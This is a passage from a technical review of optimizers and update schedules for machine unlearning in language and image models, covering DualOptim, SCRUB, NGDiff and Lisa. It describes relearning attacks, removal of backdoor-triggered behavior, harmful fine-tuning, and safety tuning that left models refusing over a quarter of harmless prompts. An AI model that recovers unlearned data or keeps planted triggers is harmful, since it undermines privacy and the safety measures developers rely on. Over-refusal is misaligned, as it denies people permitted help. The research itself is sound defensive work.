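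NPO scored zero on both kinds of knowledge in the same comparison, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' tests without a retain loss. Because the new method includes a penalty on the retain data, a fairer comparison is with NPO plus a retain loss, which scored 45.0 and 42.4 in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The new method does better on both, although the figures come from different papers.

Huang and colleagues' TOFU results don't test collapse, because even gradient ascent preserved the model's utility, which was 0.635 before unlearning and 0.633 after. They also prove that ordinary gradient descent converges without collapse under certain assumptions. The proof applies to the memorized model but not to the model they extrapolate from it. The extrapolation relies on the network behaving almost linearly near its original weights.

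### How wide is the usable range of learning rates?

An optimizer like Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so raising the rate has much the same effect as training for longer. A method that works only for a few steps should therefore also work only in a narrow range of learning rates.

*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B to forget ten TOFU authors with gradient difference. All runs used ten passes, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The paper compared AdamW and Sophia with three optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole. Sophia scales each weight's step using an estimate of its curvature.

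These spectral optimizers start from the singular value decomposition of a layer's gradient matrix, G = U Σ Vᵀ, which splits it into separate directions with strengths listed in Σ. The ideal spectral update ignores the strengths:

```
W ← W − η U Vᵀ
```

If a gradient has two directions with strengths 100 and 1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first, while the spectral update moves equally far in both. Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long, so the optimizers Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP approximate it.

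At low learning rates, the models did not forget. Above a narrow range, the training loss under AdamW and Sophia fell sharply to large negative values and performance on the retain data collapsed. With the spectral optimizers, the loss fell smoothly and performance declined gradually. SOAP had the widest usable range, even after Choi and colleagues divided each optimizer's learning rates by its best one. The comparison needs this correction because the same learning rate produces different step sizes in different optimizers.

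Utility scores can hide failure at extreme rates. The scores recovered slightly at these rates because the models kept repeating phrases such as "I don't know", which the fluency measure barely penalizes.

Choi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of loss and optimizer. The table gives the 3B model's overall score, which combines forgetting, privacy and utility, averaged over three random seeds. The retrained model scored 0.74.

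| Loss and authors to forget | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | KLShampoo | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 10 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gradient difference, 20 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| NPO, 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| NPO, 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With the unbounded loss, SOAP clearly did best, but Muon and KLShampoo did no better than Sophia. With NPO and 20 authors to forget, the optimizer made almost no difference. AdamW fell behind with NPO when there were only ten authors to forget, probably because the smaller forget set halved the number of steps and NPO converges slowly.

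The bounded loss therefore helped more than the change of optimizer. Choi and colleagues also compared answers to a few sample questions after the model had forgotten 20 authors. The models trained with gradient difference named the wrong author for the play *Long Day's Journey Into Night* under every optimizer, while the model trained with NPO and SOAP correctly named Eugene O'Neill.

In another test, Choi and colleagues extended the AdamW and Sophia runs until they had taken more time than SOAP's. Under gradient difference, both runs eventually collapsed, while SOAP's score had leveled off. But each SOAP step takes longer, so the AdamW and Sophia runs also had more steps. SOAP might collapse later too, since the gradient-difference loss has no lower bound.

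### Optimizers and resistance to relearning

A model that has forgotten without collapsing may still quickly relearn what it forgot. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget data to recover the rest. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the optimizer used for unlearning affects how well a model resists this attack.

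To their surprise, optimizers that use less information about the gradient often made unlearning more robust. The extreme case is zeroth-order optimization, which never computes a gradient. It changes all the weights slightly in a random direction u_i, compares the loss on either side, and averages over q directions:

```
g ≈ (1/q) Σ [ L(θ + μ u_i) − L(θ − μ u_i) ] / (2μ) · u_i
```

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is L averaged over small random changes to the weights. Lang and colleagues argue that a solution found this way should be robust to the weight changes from later fine-tuning.

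Lang and colleagues unlearned the Harry Potter books with gradient difference and with NPO, then fine-tuned the models on part of the forget data for 100 steps. Before this fine-tuning, the models unlearned with zeroth-order optimizers retained more of the books than the others and had lost more utility, but afterward they retained the least. Optimizers that keep only the sign of each gradient entry or momentum term only occasionally resisted relearning better than Adam. They helped more reliably when the weights were compressed to 4 bits, which can also bring back forgotten text. Sophia did worst in that test.

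The zeroth-order models may have relearned less partly because their utility was lower, since a damaged model may learn more slowly. Results from a hybrid method make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The method alternates blocks of Adam steps with equal blocks of zeroth-order steps, both on the same weighted sum of losses. The hybrid models kept their utility and still recovered far less of the books than models trained with Adam alone. On WMDP's biology questions, the hybrid models also resisted relearning better than the Adam models, but the purely zeroth-order models resisted it better than the hybrid ones when the attack lasted longer.

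Choi and colleagues ran a relearning attack on TOFU by fine-tuning their models on a tenth of the forget data. Models unlearned with SOAP then reproduced less of the forgotten text than those unlearned with AdamW, for all three forget losses. SOAP uses more information about the gradient than AdamW, so using less gradient information is not the only way to make unlearning last.

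## Experiments on shared and separate optimizer state

Forget and retain losses usually share one optimizer and therefore its running averages of past gradients. With Adam, sharing these averages affects how far each loss moves the model, even when the gradients are the same.

### Three results from the same two gradients

Take a single weight of the model. Suppose its forget gradient is always 10 and its retain gradient is always −1, so the two losses pull in opposite directions. After many steps, Adam's averages settle. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ close to 1 and ε ignored, the weight moves toward forgetting by the following amounts, in units of the learning rate:

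```
joint, one step:               m = 9       √v = 9        9/9        =  1

alternating, shared state:                 √v ≈ 7.11
    forget step                m ≈ 4.79                  4.79/7.11  ≈  0.67
    retain step                m ≈ 4.21                  4.21/7.11  ≈  0.59
    pair of steps                                                   ≈  1.27

alternating, separate state:
    forget step                m = 10      √v = 10       10/10      =  1
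    retain step                m = −1      √v = 1        −1/1       = −1
    pair of steps                                                   =  0
```

With shared state, even the retain step moves the weight toward forgetting, because large forget gradients still dominate the momentum. With separate state, the two steps cancel, although one gradient is ten times as large as the other.

Separate state therefore rescales the losses separately for each model weight, which no single loss coefficient can do. For this weight, the effect is the same as multiplying the forget loss by 0.1. For another weight with gradients of 1 and −10, it would be the same as multiplying the retain loss by 0.1.

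With separate optimizer state, gradient noise changes the balance between the forget and retain losses. If a gradient has mean μ and its batch noise has standard deviation s, the average Adam step is about μ/√(μ² + s²). Suppose the forget gradient has μ = 10 and s = 30, and the retain gradient has μ = −1 and s = 1. The average steps are then 0.32 and −0.71, so the weight moves toward retaining. A larger batch reduces the noise, so each loss's batch size acts partly as a loss weight.

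### Loss weights that stop working

Suppose a developer multiplies the forget loss by a constant w. The same weight then moves as follows:

| Forget weight w | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one step | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Alternating, shared state, pair of steps | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Alternating, separate state, pair of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jean, Firat and Johnson (2019) pointed out this problem in *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning*, where they trained one model to translate English into both German and French. They noted that scaling a task's gradients is ineffective if each task has its own Adam optimizer. They also warned against using a shared optimizer with a different learning rate for each task, because momentum mixes the tasks at every update. In the example above, raising the learning rate of the retain steps under shared state would move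 the weight faster toward forgetting. Jean and colleagues gave each task its own optimizer and scaled the learning rates instead of the gradients.

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a partial version of this invariance for ordinary Adam. In the image networks they studied, the tasks share most layers but each has its own output layers. Constant loss weights cancel in each task's output layers, which receive gradients only from that task's loss, but not in the shared layers. Unlearning usually trains the same parameters on both losses, so the loss weights cancel only if the developer keeps separate optimizer state for each loss.

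In experiments on street and indoor scenes, Elich and colleagues found that giving each task its own Adam optimizer beat sharing one in almost all cases. They also found that gradient lengths differed more between tasks than between images, while gradient angles varied about as much between images as between tasks. This suggests that balancing gradient lengths may matter more than removing conflict between gradients.

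The cancellation is exact only for constant weights. If a developer using separate state cuts the forget weight from 1 to 0.1, the forget steps at first shrink to a tenth of their size, then grow back as the average of squared gradients adjusts. With β₂ = 0.999, they reach 16% of their original size after 1,000 forget steps and 77% after 5,000. With β₂ = 0.95, they reach 79% after 100.

Shared state has a related problem when loss weights change during training. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) show in *MAdam* that Adam's average of squared gradients still reflects the old weights after the change. This matters for any method that adjusts a loss weight during training, including one with a constraint multiplier.

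### How Adam can turn agreement into conflict

Liu and colleagues also show that Adam can raise a loss that plain gradient descent would lower. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_f = (8, 4) and g_r = (2, −3). The inner product is 4, so the gradients do not conflict. Their sum is (10, 1), and a small plain step against it lowers both losses. In steady state, Adam rescales the sum to (1, 1):

```
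                        change in L_f      change in L_r
plain step, (10, 1):       −84 η              −17 η
Adam step, (1, 1):         −12 η               +1 η
```

The first weight mattered most to the combined gradient, but Adam moves both weights equally, and the second weight's movement raises the retain loss.

Separate state avoids this in the idealized case. The forget step is (1, 1) and the retain step is (1, −1), so together they move the weights by (2, 0) and lower both losses. With constant gradients, equal learning rates and one step for each loss, this holds for any number of weights, because the steps cancel wherever the two gradients have opposite signs and lower both losses wherever the signs agree. Noise or unequal numbers of steps can break this guarantee.

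MAdam takes a different approach. It keeps running averages of the squared gradients and of the products of gradients from different losses, then combines them using the current loss weights. For two losses, this gives

```
C = w_f² · avg(g_f²) + 2 w_f w_r · avg(g_f g_r) + w_r² · avg(g_r²)
```

MAdam divides the combined gradient by √C and passes the result to ordinary Adam. It needs three extra averages per model weight, and this number grows quadratically with the number of losses.

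The correction clearly helps when loss weights change. When they are constant, C is the average square of the combined gradient, which Adam already estimates, so MAdam would also take the step (1, 1) in the example and raise the retain loss. Yet Liu and colleagues report that, with fixed weights, the average error fell from 10.99 to 10.00 on SARCOS, a robot-arm dataset with seven outputs. They kept the Adam baseline's learning rate, so some of that gain might disappear with retuning. Their experiments cover vision, physics and medical images, but not language models.

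### DualOptim

Zhong and colleagues proposed separate state for unlearning in DualOptim (2025). The method alternates between T_f forget steps and T_r retain steps:

```
repeat:
    T_f times:  θ = θ − Adam(S_f, ∇L_f(θ))
    T_r times:  θ = θ − step(S_r, ∇L_r(θ))
```

The forget loss always uses Adam, because its gradients vary greatly in size. The retain loss uses whichever optimizer originally trained the model, such as SGD for many image networks.

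According to a theorem in the paper, the largest possible variance of the weights under SGD is never higher with separate momentum than with shared momentum. This variance measures how much the weights would differ between runs with different random batches. The theorem assumes smooth losses, batch noise with bounded variance, and no correlation between forget and retain gradients.

The proof uses how much each gradient has moved the weights so far. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a forget gradient that arrived five rounds ago has moved them by 4.7 times its own size under separate momentum and 6.9 times under shared momentum. Both figures approach 10 over time. Part of separate momentum's advantage in the theorem therefore comes from its slower response to each gradient.

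The theorem compares only upper bounds on the variance, so the actual variance could still be higher with separate momentum. The proof includes no example to support its claim that training can reach these bounds. The theorem also does not show that the average run ends at a better model. It assumes uncorrelated gradients, which excludes sustained conflict between the losses, and it applies to SGD, so it does not cover the Adam half of DualOptim.

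An experiment on images separates the effects of momentum and Adam. It used SFRon, an existing unlearning method, to make ResNet-18 unlearn five forget sets, each a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The gap below is the average distance from a retrained network, in percentage points, over four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test images, and the success of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. The spread is the average standard deviation across forget sets.

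| Optimizers | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| One shared SGD | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| Separate SGD for each loss | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| One shared Adam | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Separate Adam for each loss | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam for forgetting, SGD for retaining | 0.44 | 0.66 |

With SGD, the case the theorem covers, separating the optimizer state reduced the spread only slightly and widened the gap. With Adam, it halved the spread and more than halved the gap. Most of this benefit probably comes from the separate averages of squared gradients, which rebalance the losses.

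On the same task, DualOptim also reduced the gap for two other unlearning methods, from 3.47 to 0.93 for SalUn and from 2.33 to 0.88 for SCRUB. For image generators trained on ImageNet, DualOptim lowered SFRon's average FID from 17.44 to 15.25, and the generators still produced no recognizable images of the forgotten classes.

These results still required tuning. With DualOptim added, SalUn used a forget learning rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ on SVHN, a 52-fold difference.

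For language models, Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of training Phi-1.5 to say "I don't know" about TOFU's invented authors. The scores average forgetting and remaining ability:

| Authors to forget | Joint | Alternating, shared state | DualOptim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.546 | 0.580 |
| 20 | 0.531 | 0.560 | 0.581 |

Alternating between the forget and retain objectives scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher with separate optimizer state than with shared state. However, DualOptim used a separate learning rate for forgetting, slightly below the one for retaining, while the joint baseline kept published settings. In their next paper, Zhong and colleagues call the benefit for language models relatively marginal.

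### DualOptim+

That paper (May 2026) introduces DualOptim+, which keeps a base state B for both losses and a delta state for each. A forget step updates the momentum as follows, with bias corrections omitted:

```
Δ_f = β Δ_f + (1 − β)(g_f − B)
m   = B + Δ_f
update θ with m
B   = β B + (1 − β) g_f
```

A retain step does the same with Δ_r and g_r. The squared gradients have their own base and delta states. Their sum can become negative, so the method takes its absolute value before the square root.

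Zhong and colleagues describe DualOptim+ as an adaptive compromise between shared and separate state, and support this with two limiting cases. If both losses have the same average gradient, the deltas go to zero and only the shared base remains. If the average gradients oppose each other in the exact proportion needed to cancel, the base goes to zero and only the deltas remain.

Shared and separate momentum are the same when the two gradients are equal, so the first case doesn't distinguish the methods. Under strict alternation with constant gradients, B + Δ_f and B + Δ_r always equal the forget and retain gradients, respectively. DualOptim+ then behaves like separate state, including in the one-weight example, where its two steps cancel.

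The difference appears when gradients change. Expanding the update rule gives

```
B + Δ_f = (running average of g_f) + (B − running average of B at forget steps)
```

The first term is the momentum that DualOptim would use, and the second is the recent change in the shared average. A forget step therefore also depends on recent retain gradients. The theorem covers only average gradients, so it does not show whether this dependence helps.

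DualOptim+ also needs more memory. Adam keeps two averages per weight, DualOptim keeps four, and DualOptim+ keeps six. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing these averages at 32 bits per number takes 56, 112 and 168 GB, respectively. Storing them in 8 bits reduces the totals for DualOptim and DualOptim+ to about 28 and 42 GB. On Phi-1.5, the 8-bit version of DualOptim+ used 33.7 GB per GPU, compared with 33.3 GB for ordinary alternation.

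### The four methods on TOFU

Zhong and colleagues compared joint updating, alternation with shared state, DualOptim and DualOptim+ on five sets of TOFU authors. The overall score gives equal weight to forgetting and utility. One forget loss trains the model to say "I don't know", and the other raises the entropy of its predictions. These are the scores for forgetting ten authors:

| Model and forget loss | Joint | Alternating, shared | DualOptim | DualOptim+ |
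|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, "I don't know" | 50.9 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| Phi-1.5, entropy | 62.6 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, "I don't know" | 65.0 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |

Replacing joint updating with alternation produced 70% to 91% of the total gain. Separating the optimizer state added at most about one point, and DualOptim+ added another 0.1 to 1.6 points.

The appendices show that the first step of this comparison, from joint to alternating updates, changed the number of forget batches as well as the order of updates. All methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 300 steps. Joint updating used a forget batch at every step, while the alternating methods took one forget step for every five retain steps, so they used about 50 forget batches instead of 300. As expected, the jointly trained models forgot more by most measures and had much lower utility. Some of the gain from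 alternating may therefore be movement along the same trade-off curve between forgetting and utility.

Two further tests on Phi-1.5 address this concern. In the first, Zhong and colleagues varied the forget weight for joint updating from 0.1 to 1 and, separately, the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. The best overall score was 53.8. Lowering the forget weight to 0.1 raised utility from 36.9 to 42.8, which was still lower than with the alternating methods. They did not vary the number of steps or try forget weights below 0.1.

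In the second test, they varied the number of retain steps per forget step:

| Retain steps per forget step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, shared state | 55.8 | 56.1 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| DualOptim | 56.5 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| DualOptim+ | 59.1 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 58.2 |

Alternation with shared state scored 2 points more than the best joint run even with equal numbers of forget and retain steps, so its advantage does not depend on the five-to-one schedule. In this test, separate state and DualOptim+ each added about as much as alternation did. But DualOptim's score rises and falls by more than a point between neighboring schedules, so differences of that size may be noise.

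The advantage of alternation also depends on which weights are trained. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 20 authors with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, alternation with shared state scored 62.0 with the "I don't know" loss and 81.7 with the entropy loss, below the 65.5 and 84.5 for joint updating. DualOptim+ scored 65.9 and 84.9, both only about 0.4 points above joint updating.

Separate state could work poorly with NPO because Adam averages kept only for the forget loss shrink along with NPO's gradient, which cancels much of the slowdown that protects the model from collapse. With β₂ = 0.95, as in these experiments, this would take only tens of forget steps. On Phi-1.5 with NPO, DualOptim scored 0.2 points above shared state when forgetting two authors, 0.1 below for ten and 0.5 below for twenty. These differences are too small to confirm the explanation, but they show no benefit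 from separate state.

### Real people and safety tuning

Zhong and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn facts about 20 real people that it had learned before the experiments. The second and fourth rows below give average scores on five tests of general ability. The original model averaged 56.9 on these tests.

| Forget loss and measure | Joint | Alternating, shared | DualOptim | DualOptim+ |
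|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", overall | 53.3 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| "I don't know", general ability | 45.0 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 47.8 |
| Entropy, overall | 61.3 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| Entropy, general ability | 44.8 | 48.0 | 41.7 | 51.4 |

Fully separate state did worse than shared state in three of the four rows. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With the entropy loss, the score fell from 76.1 before unlearning to 63.7 with shared state and 37.1 with fully separate state (DualOptim), but only to 73.4 with DualOptim+.

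Adam's response to noise may explain part of this. If the model already fits the retain data, the retain gradients are small and consist mostly of noise. With separate state, Adam divides this noise by the noise's own average size, which is also small, so each retain step still moves a typical weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate in a random direction. With shared state, the larger forget gradients keep the divisor high and these random movements small. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

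Small differences in these results are hard to interpret. Storing DualOptim+'s averages in 8 bits should at best leave performance unchanged, yet with the "I don't know" loss it raised the overall score from 52.9 to 55.5. That 2.6-point increase is larger than any difference between the four methods in the first row.

The safety-tuning experiment matched the methods more closely. Each method started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on Alpaca and trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety instructions. Joint updating sampled batches from the mixture, while the alternating methods took one safety step for every ten ordinary steps. Every run used the same learning rate and made three passes through the data. The table gives averages over three random seeds, in percent.

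| Measure | Before | Joint | Alternating, shared | DualOptim | DualOptim+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | 46.4 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| General ability | 30.6 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| Over-refusal | 0.4 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 28.1 |

All four methods made the model much safer but also made it refuse more than a quarter of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Joint updating had the lowest over-refusal rate and DualOptim the highest, only 2.3 points apart. DualOptim+ gave safe answers slightly more often than joint updating, at almost the same over-refusal rate. The choice of method mattered far less here than on TOFU, perhaps because the data ratios matched. Another possible reason is that both losses were ordinary training losses on desired answers, which conflict less than forgetting and retaining.

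### Normalizing whole gradients

A developer can also balance the two losses without keeping separate averages. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, introduced normalized gradient difference (NGDiff), which divides each gradient by its length before adding them:

```
u = g_f / ‖g_f‖ + g_r / ‖g_r‖
```

The inner products with the two gradients are

```
g_f · u = ‖g_f‖ (1 + cos)
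g_r · u = ‖g_r‖ (1 + cos)
```

Neither value can be negative, so a small enough plain step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the earlier example with g_f = (30, 10) and g_r = (−1, 2), normalization changes the inner product with the retain gradient from −5 to about 1.9.

Separate Adam state balances the losses for each weight, using averages over many steps, whereas NGDiff balances them across the whole model at once, using only the current gradients. NGDiff therefore needs no extra optimizer state and preserves the relative sizes of the entries within each gradient. As with Adam, multiplying a loss by a constant has no effect. The guarantee covers plain gradient steps, but passing u through Adam could reverse its effect on one of the losses, as in the two-weight example above.

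Every ten steps, NGDiff also adjusts its learning rate. It measures the retain loss at the current weights and at one step on either side, fits a parabola and picks the step size that minimizes it:

```
η = (g_r · u) / (uᵀ H_r u)
```

This ties the speed of forgetting to the retain loss. As g_r shrinks toward zero, so does the learning rate. A model exactly at its retain minimum would never start to forget under full-batch training. In practice, batch noise keeps the measured gradient above zero.

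Bu and colleagues report that NGDiff achieves 40% higher utility than other methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, at a comparable level of forgetting. NGDiff combines normalization with an automatic learning rate, so this figure does not measure how much the normalization contributes.

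## Experiments on alternation schedules and unequal learning rates

With alternating updating, a developer has to choose how many steps to take on one loss before switching to the other. The one-weight example with minima at 1 and −1 shows why this matters. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of plain gradient descent moves the weight a tenth of the way to the current loss's minimum. A block of K steps therefore shrinks the distance to that minimum by a factor ρ = 0.9^K. After many blocks, the weight cycles between x and −x, where

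```
1 − x = ρ (1 + x),   so   x = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)
```

The sum of the two losses is lowest at 0, so the value of x at the end of each block is its distance from the best compromise. This distance is about 0.05 for K = 1, 0.48 for K = 10 and 0.99 for K = 50. Long blocks leave the model wherever the last block pulled it. The Lie bracket describes the effect of order only for small steps, so it does not apply to movements this large.

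A lower learning rate also reduces the swing. With blocks of 50 steps, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces x from 0.99 to 0.25, and lowering it to 0.001 reduces x to 0.025.

### SCRUB

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, introduced SCRUB, an unlearning method that alternates between whole passes through the forget data and whole passes through the retain data. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Let d(x) be the KL divergence between the output probabilities of that copy and those of the model in training. The two losses are

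```
L_f = − mean of d(x) over the forget data
L_r = mean of [ α · d(x) + γ · ordinary training loss ] over the retain data
```

where α and γ are fixed weights. Kurmanji and colleagues found the sum of these losses hard to minimize directly, because training oscillated. SCRUB instead makes a forget pass, then a retain pass, and repeats. After several rounds it stops the forget passes and makes only retain passes, to repair any remaining damage. They compare this recipe to GAN training, although SCRUB has only one set of weights.

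Experiments with a small ResNet and a few hundred images from five CIFAR-10 classes tested the parts of a schedule that alternates forget and retain passes, then ends with a retain-only phase. With forget passes only, the network forgot, but its errors on retained and validation images rose too. With too few forget passes, the error on the forget images fell again later in training. Without the final retain-only phase, the network never reached a good balance between forgetting and retaining, even in a longer run. The full schedule produced a high error on the forget images and low errors on the retained and validation images.

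The closing phase may not always be necessary. In six of the twelve setups whose settings the paper lists, the numbers of forget and retain passes are equal, so under the paper's pseudocode there is no closing phase, though each round still ends with a retain pass. Kurmanji and colleagues also start with a learning rate of 0.0005 and cut it to a tenth after some passes, which they call crucial for controlling the oscillation. In the one-weight example, the same cut reduces the swing for 50-step blocks by three quarters, so the falling rate may partly substitute for the closing phase.

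Equal numbers of passes over the forget and retain sets can also mean very unequal numbers of steps. An experiment that made a ResNet forget a whole CIFAR-10 class used batches of 512 forget images and 128 retain images. If the class has about 4,000 of the 40,000 training images, a forget pass takes 8 steps and a retain pass takes 281.

In a larger test, the network had to forget 400 images that made up one class of CIFAR-100. Kurmanji and colleagues compared SCRUB with a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on retain data and the flipped loss on forget data. These are average error rates over three runs, in percent:

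| Model | Test images | Retain images | Forget images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Retrained without the class | 36.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weighted sum | 43.2 | 6.9 | 49.5 |
| SCRUB | 38.3 | 0.8 | 100 |

SCRUB was better on all three measures, but it also used different losses, so alternation may not explain the whole difference.

When the forget images make up a whole class, the target error is 100%, because a network retrained without them has never seen the class. If the images are only part of a class, a retrained network classifies some of them correctly, and an unusually high error can reveal which images the developer removed. For these cases, Kurmanji and colleagues save the model after every pass, measure the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind, and return to the saved model whose forget error is closest to that value. This stopping rule needs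 no retrained model, but it does not help if the forget error is still too low when training ends.

### Later tests of SCRUB's schedule

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used SCRUB to remove the effects of manipulated training images when the developer had identified only some of them. They ran 1,000 steps and took forget steps only during the first 200. They lowered the learning rate to 0.0025 because the original rate made training unstable. That is still five times Kurmanji and colleagues' starting rate, so a rate that works in one setup does not reliably work in another.

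In one test, half of the images in two classes had the other class's label. SCRUB improved gradually as the developer identified more of these images. In the other test, a small white pattern in the corner of an image made the network assign it to class zero. SCRUB worked in this test only when the developer had identified most of the manipulated images, and only at certain values of α.

The long retain-only phase may have contributed to this failure. Any manipulated images that the developer has not found are still in the retain data, so the 800 steps meant to repair the model also reinforce the unwanted behavior. Even retraining from scratch failed for the same reason when 80% of the manipulated images had been identified. Goel and colleagues did not vary the split between the first 200 steps and the rest, so their results do not show how much the retain-only phase contributed.

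Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, varied the schedule. They take q retain steps for every forget step during the first part of unlearning, then only retain steps. They judge unlearning by ε, which limits how much the unlearned model can differ from one that never saw the forget data. Any test result can be at most e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other, so at ε = 0 no test can tell the models apart.

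To measure this, they trained and unlearned a network many times, each time with a random half of 4,500 candidate images in the forget set. An automated attacker then used the unlearned network to guess which images had been in the forget set. More correct guesses give a higher lower bound on ε, at 95% confidence. The table lists these bounds for a small network on CIFAR-100, where ten of the 50 passes used interleaved steps.

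| Retain steps per forget step | 1 | 2 | 4 | No forget steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget and retain images from different classes | 0 | 18 | 66 | 84 |
| Forget images chosen at random | 101 | 100 | 96 | 82 |

When the classes differed, frequent forget steps made the attack fail completely. (An appendix gives 15 instead of 18 for the middle schedule.) But q = 4 has only a quarter as many forget steps as q = 1 over the same ten passes, so the result does not separate the effect of the order of the steps from the effect of their number.

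No schedule worked with a random forget set, and the attack did better than when the network had trained only on the retain data. The forget steps may leave traces of their own. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since the network classified 59% of the forget images correctly with or without forget steps.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) ran SCRUB on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 5 passes but gave most other methods 10, because using retain data doubles the computation. A comparison at those settings therefore partly reflects the length of training. On TOFU, Zhong and colleagues got most of their gain by replacing joint updating with alternation, and the ratio of retain to forget steps made little difference.

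### Lisa

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model cannot always filter out harmful examples in their data. In *Lazy Safety Alignment for Large Language Models against Harmful Fine-tuning*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried alternating between blocks of steps on safety data and blocks on the customer's data. They started with a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model. The customer's data was 5,000 examples, mostly movie-review sentences from SST-2, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They measured a harmful score, which is the percentage of 1,000 malicious instructions that get an answer a moderation model classifies as unsafe.

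Ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating between 500 steps of safety training and 500 steps on the customer's task reduced it to 46.0, but using fewer safety steps gave less protection. The table also lists an improved method, Lisa, and its accuracy on the customer's task.

| Safety steps | Customer steps | Harmful score, plain alternation | Harmful score, Lisa | Task accuracy, Lisa |
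|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6 |
| 700 | 300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4 |
| 300 | 700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.7 |
| 100 | 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 0 | 1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0 |

With few safety steps, the loss on safety data rose sharply during training and the gradient of the summed loss did not settle near zero. With 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps, the gradient came close to zero and the weights moved least between blocks. In both this version and the published one, *Lisa* (2024), Huang and colleagues suspect that the other schedules failed because each block moved the model too far toward its own data.

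The one-weight example behaves similarly. Suppose the safety loss has its minimum at 1 and the customer's loss at −1. With 5 safety steps and 45 customer steps per round, the weight ends each customer block at −0.99, and the next safety block brings it back only to −0.18. The weight is in a stable cycle, but the cycle stays on the customer's side of the midpoint.

The proportion of steps is also part of the problem. A schedule of 100 safety steps followed by 900 customer steps gives the safety loss a tenth of the training, which would favor the customer's loss even if training switched between the two every few steps. Taking one safety step after every nine customer steps would keep that proportion and test the effect of block length alone.

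Lisa adds a proximal term, a penalty on the distance from the weights at the start of the block:

```
safety block:    minimize  L_safety(θ)   + (p/2) ‖θ − θ_start‖²
customer block:  minimize  L_customer(θ) + (p/2) ‖θ − θ_start‖²
```

In the one-weight example, if each block runs until the weight reaches that block's minimum, the weight ends at a distance of 1/(1 + 2p) from the midpoint. This distance is 0.33 for p = 1 and 0.05 for p = 10, and running the blocks longer doesn't change it. The penalty therefore keeps the weight near the midpoint even when the blocks are long, as short blocks would without it.

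Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if p > L, where L is the largest rate at which the gradients can change as the weights move. The theorem also assumes that the weights keep returning close to some limit point and that the losses satisfy a technical condition on their shape. Under these assumptions,

```
∇L_safety(θ after a safety block) + ∇L_customer(θ after a customer block) → 0
```

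The two gradients can cancel without the model reaching a minimum of the summed loss, because they are taken at different points. With p = 2 in the example, the weight alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, where the gradients are −0.8 and 0.8. These cancel, but the minimum is at 0. The theorem therefore allows training to end in a steady cycle.

Huang and colleagues also say that a large enough penalty is necessary to guarantee convergence, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. The one-weight example settles into its cycle even with p = 0. For a language model, L is hard to estimate, so a developer still has to tune p. With 100 safety steps per round, the results were

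| Penalty strength p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
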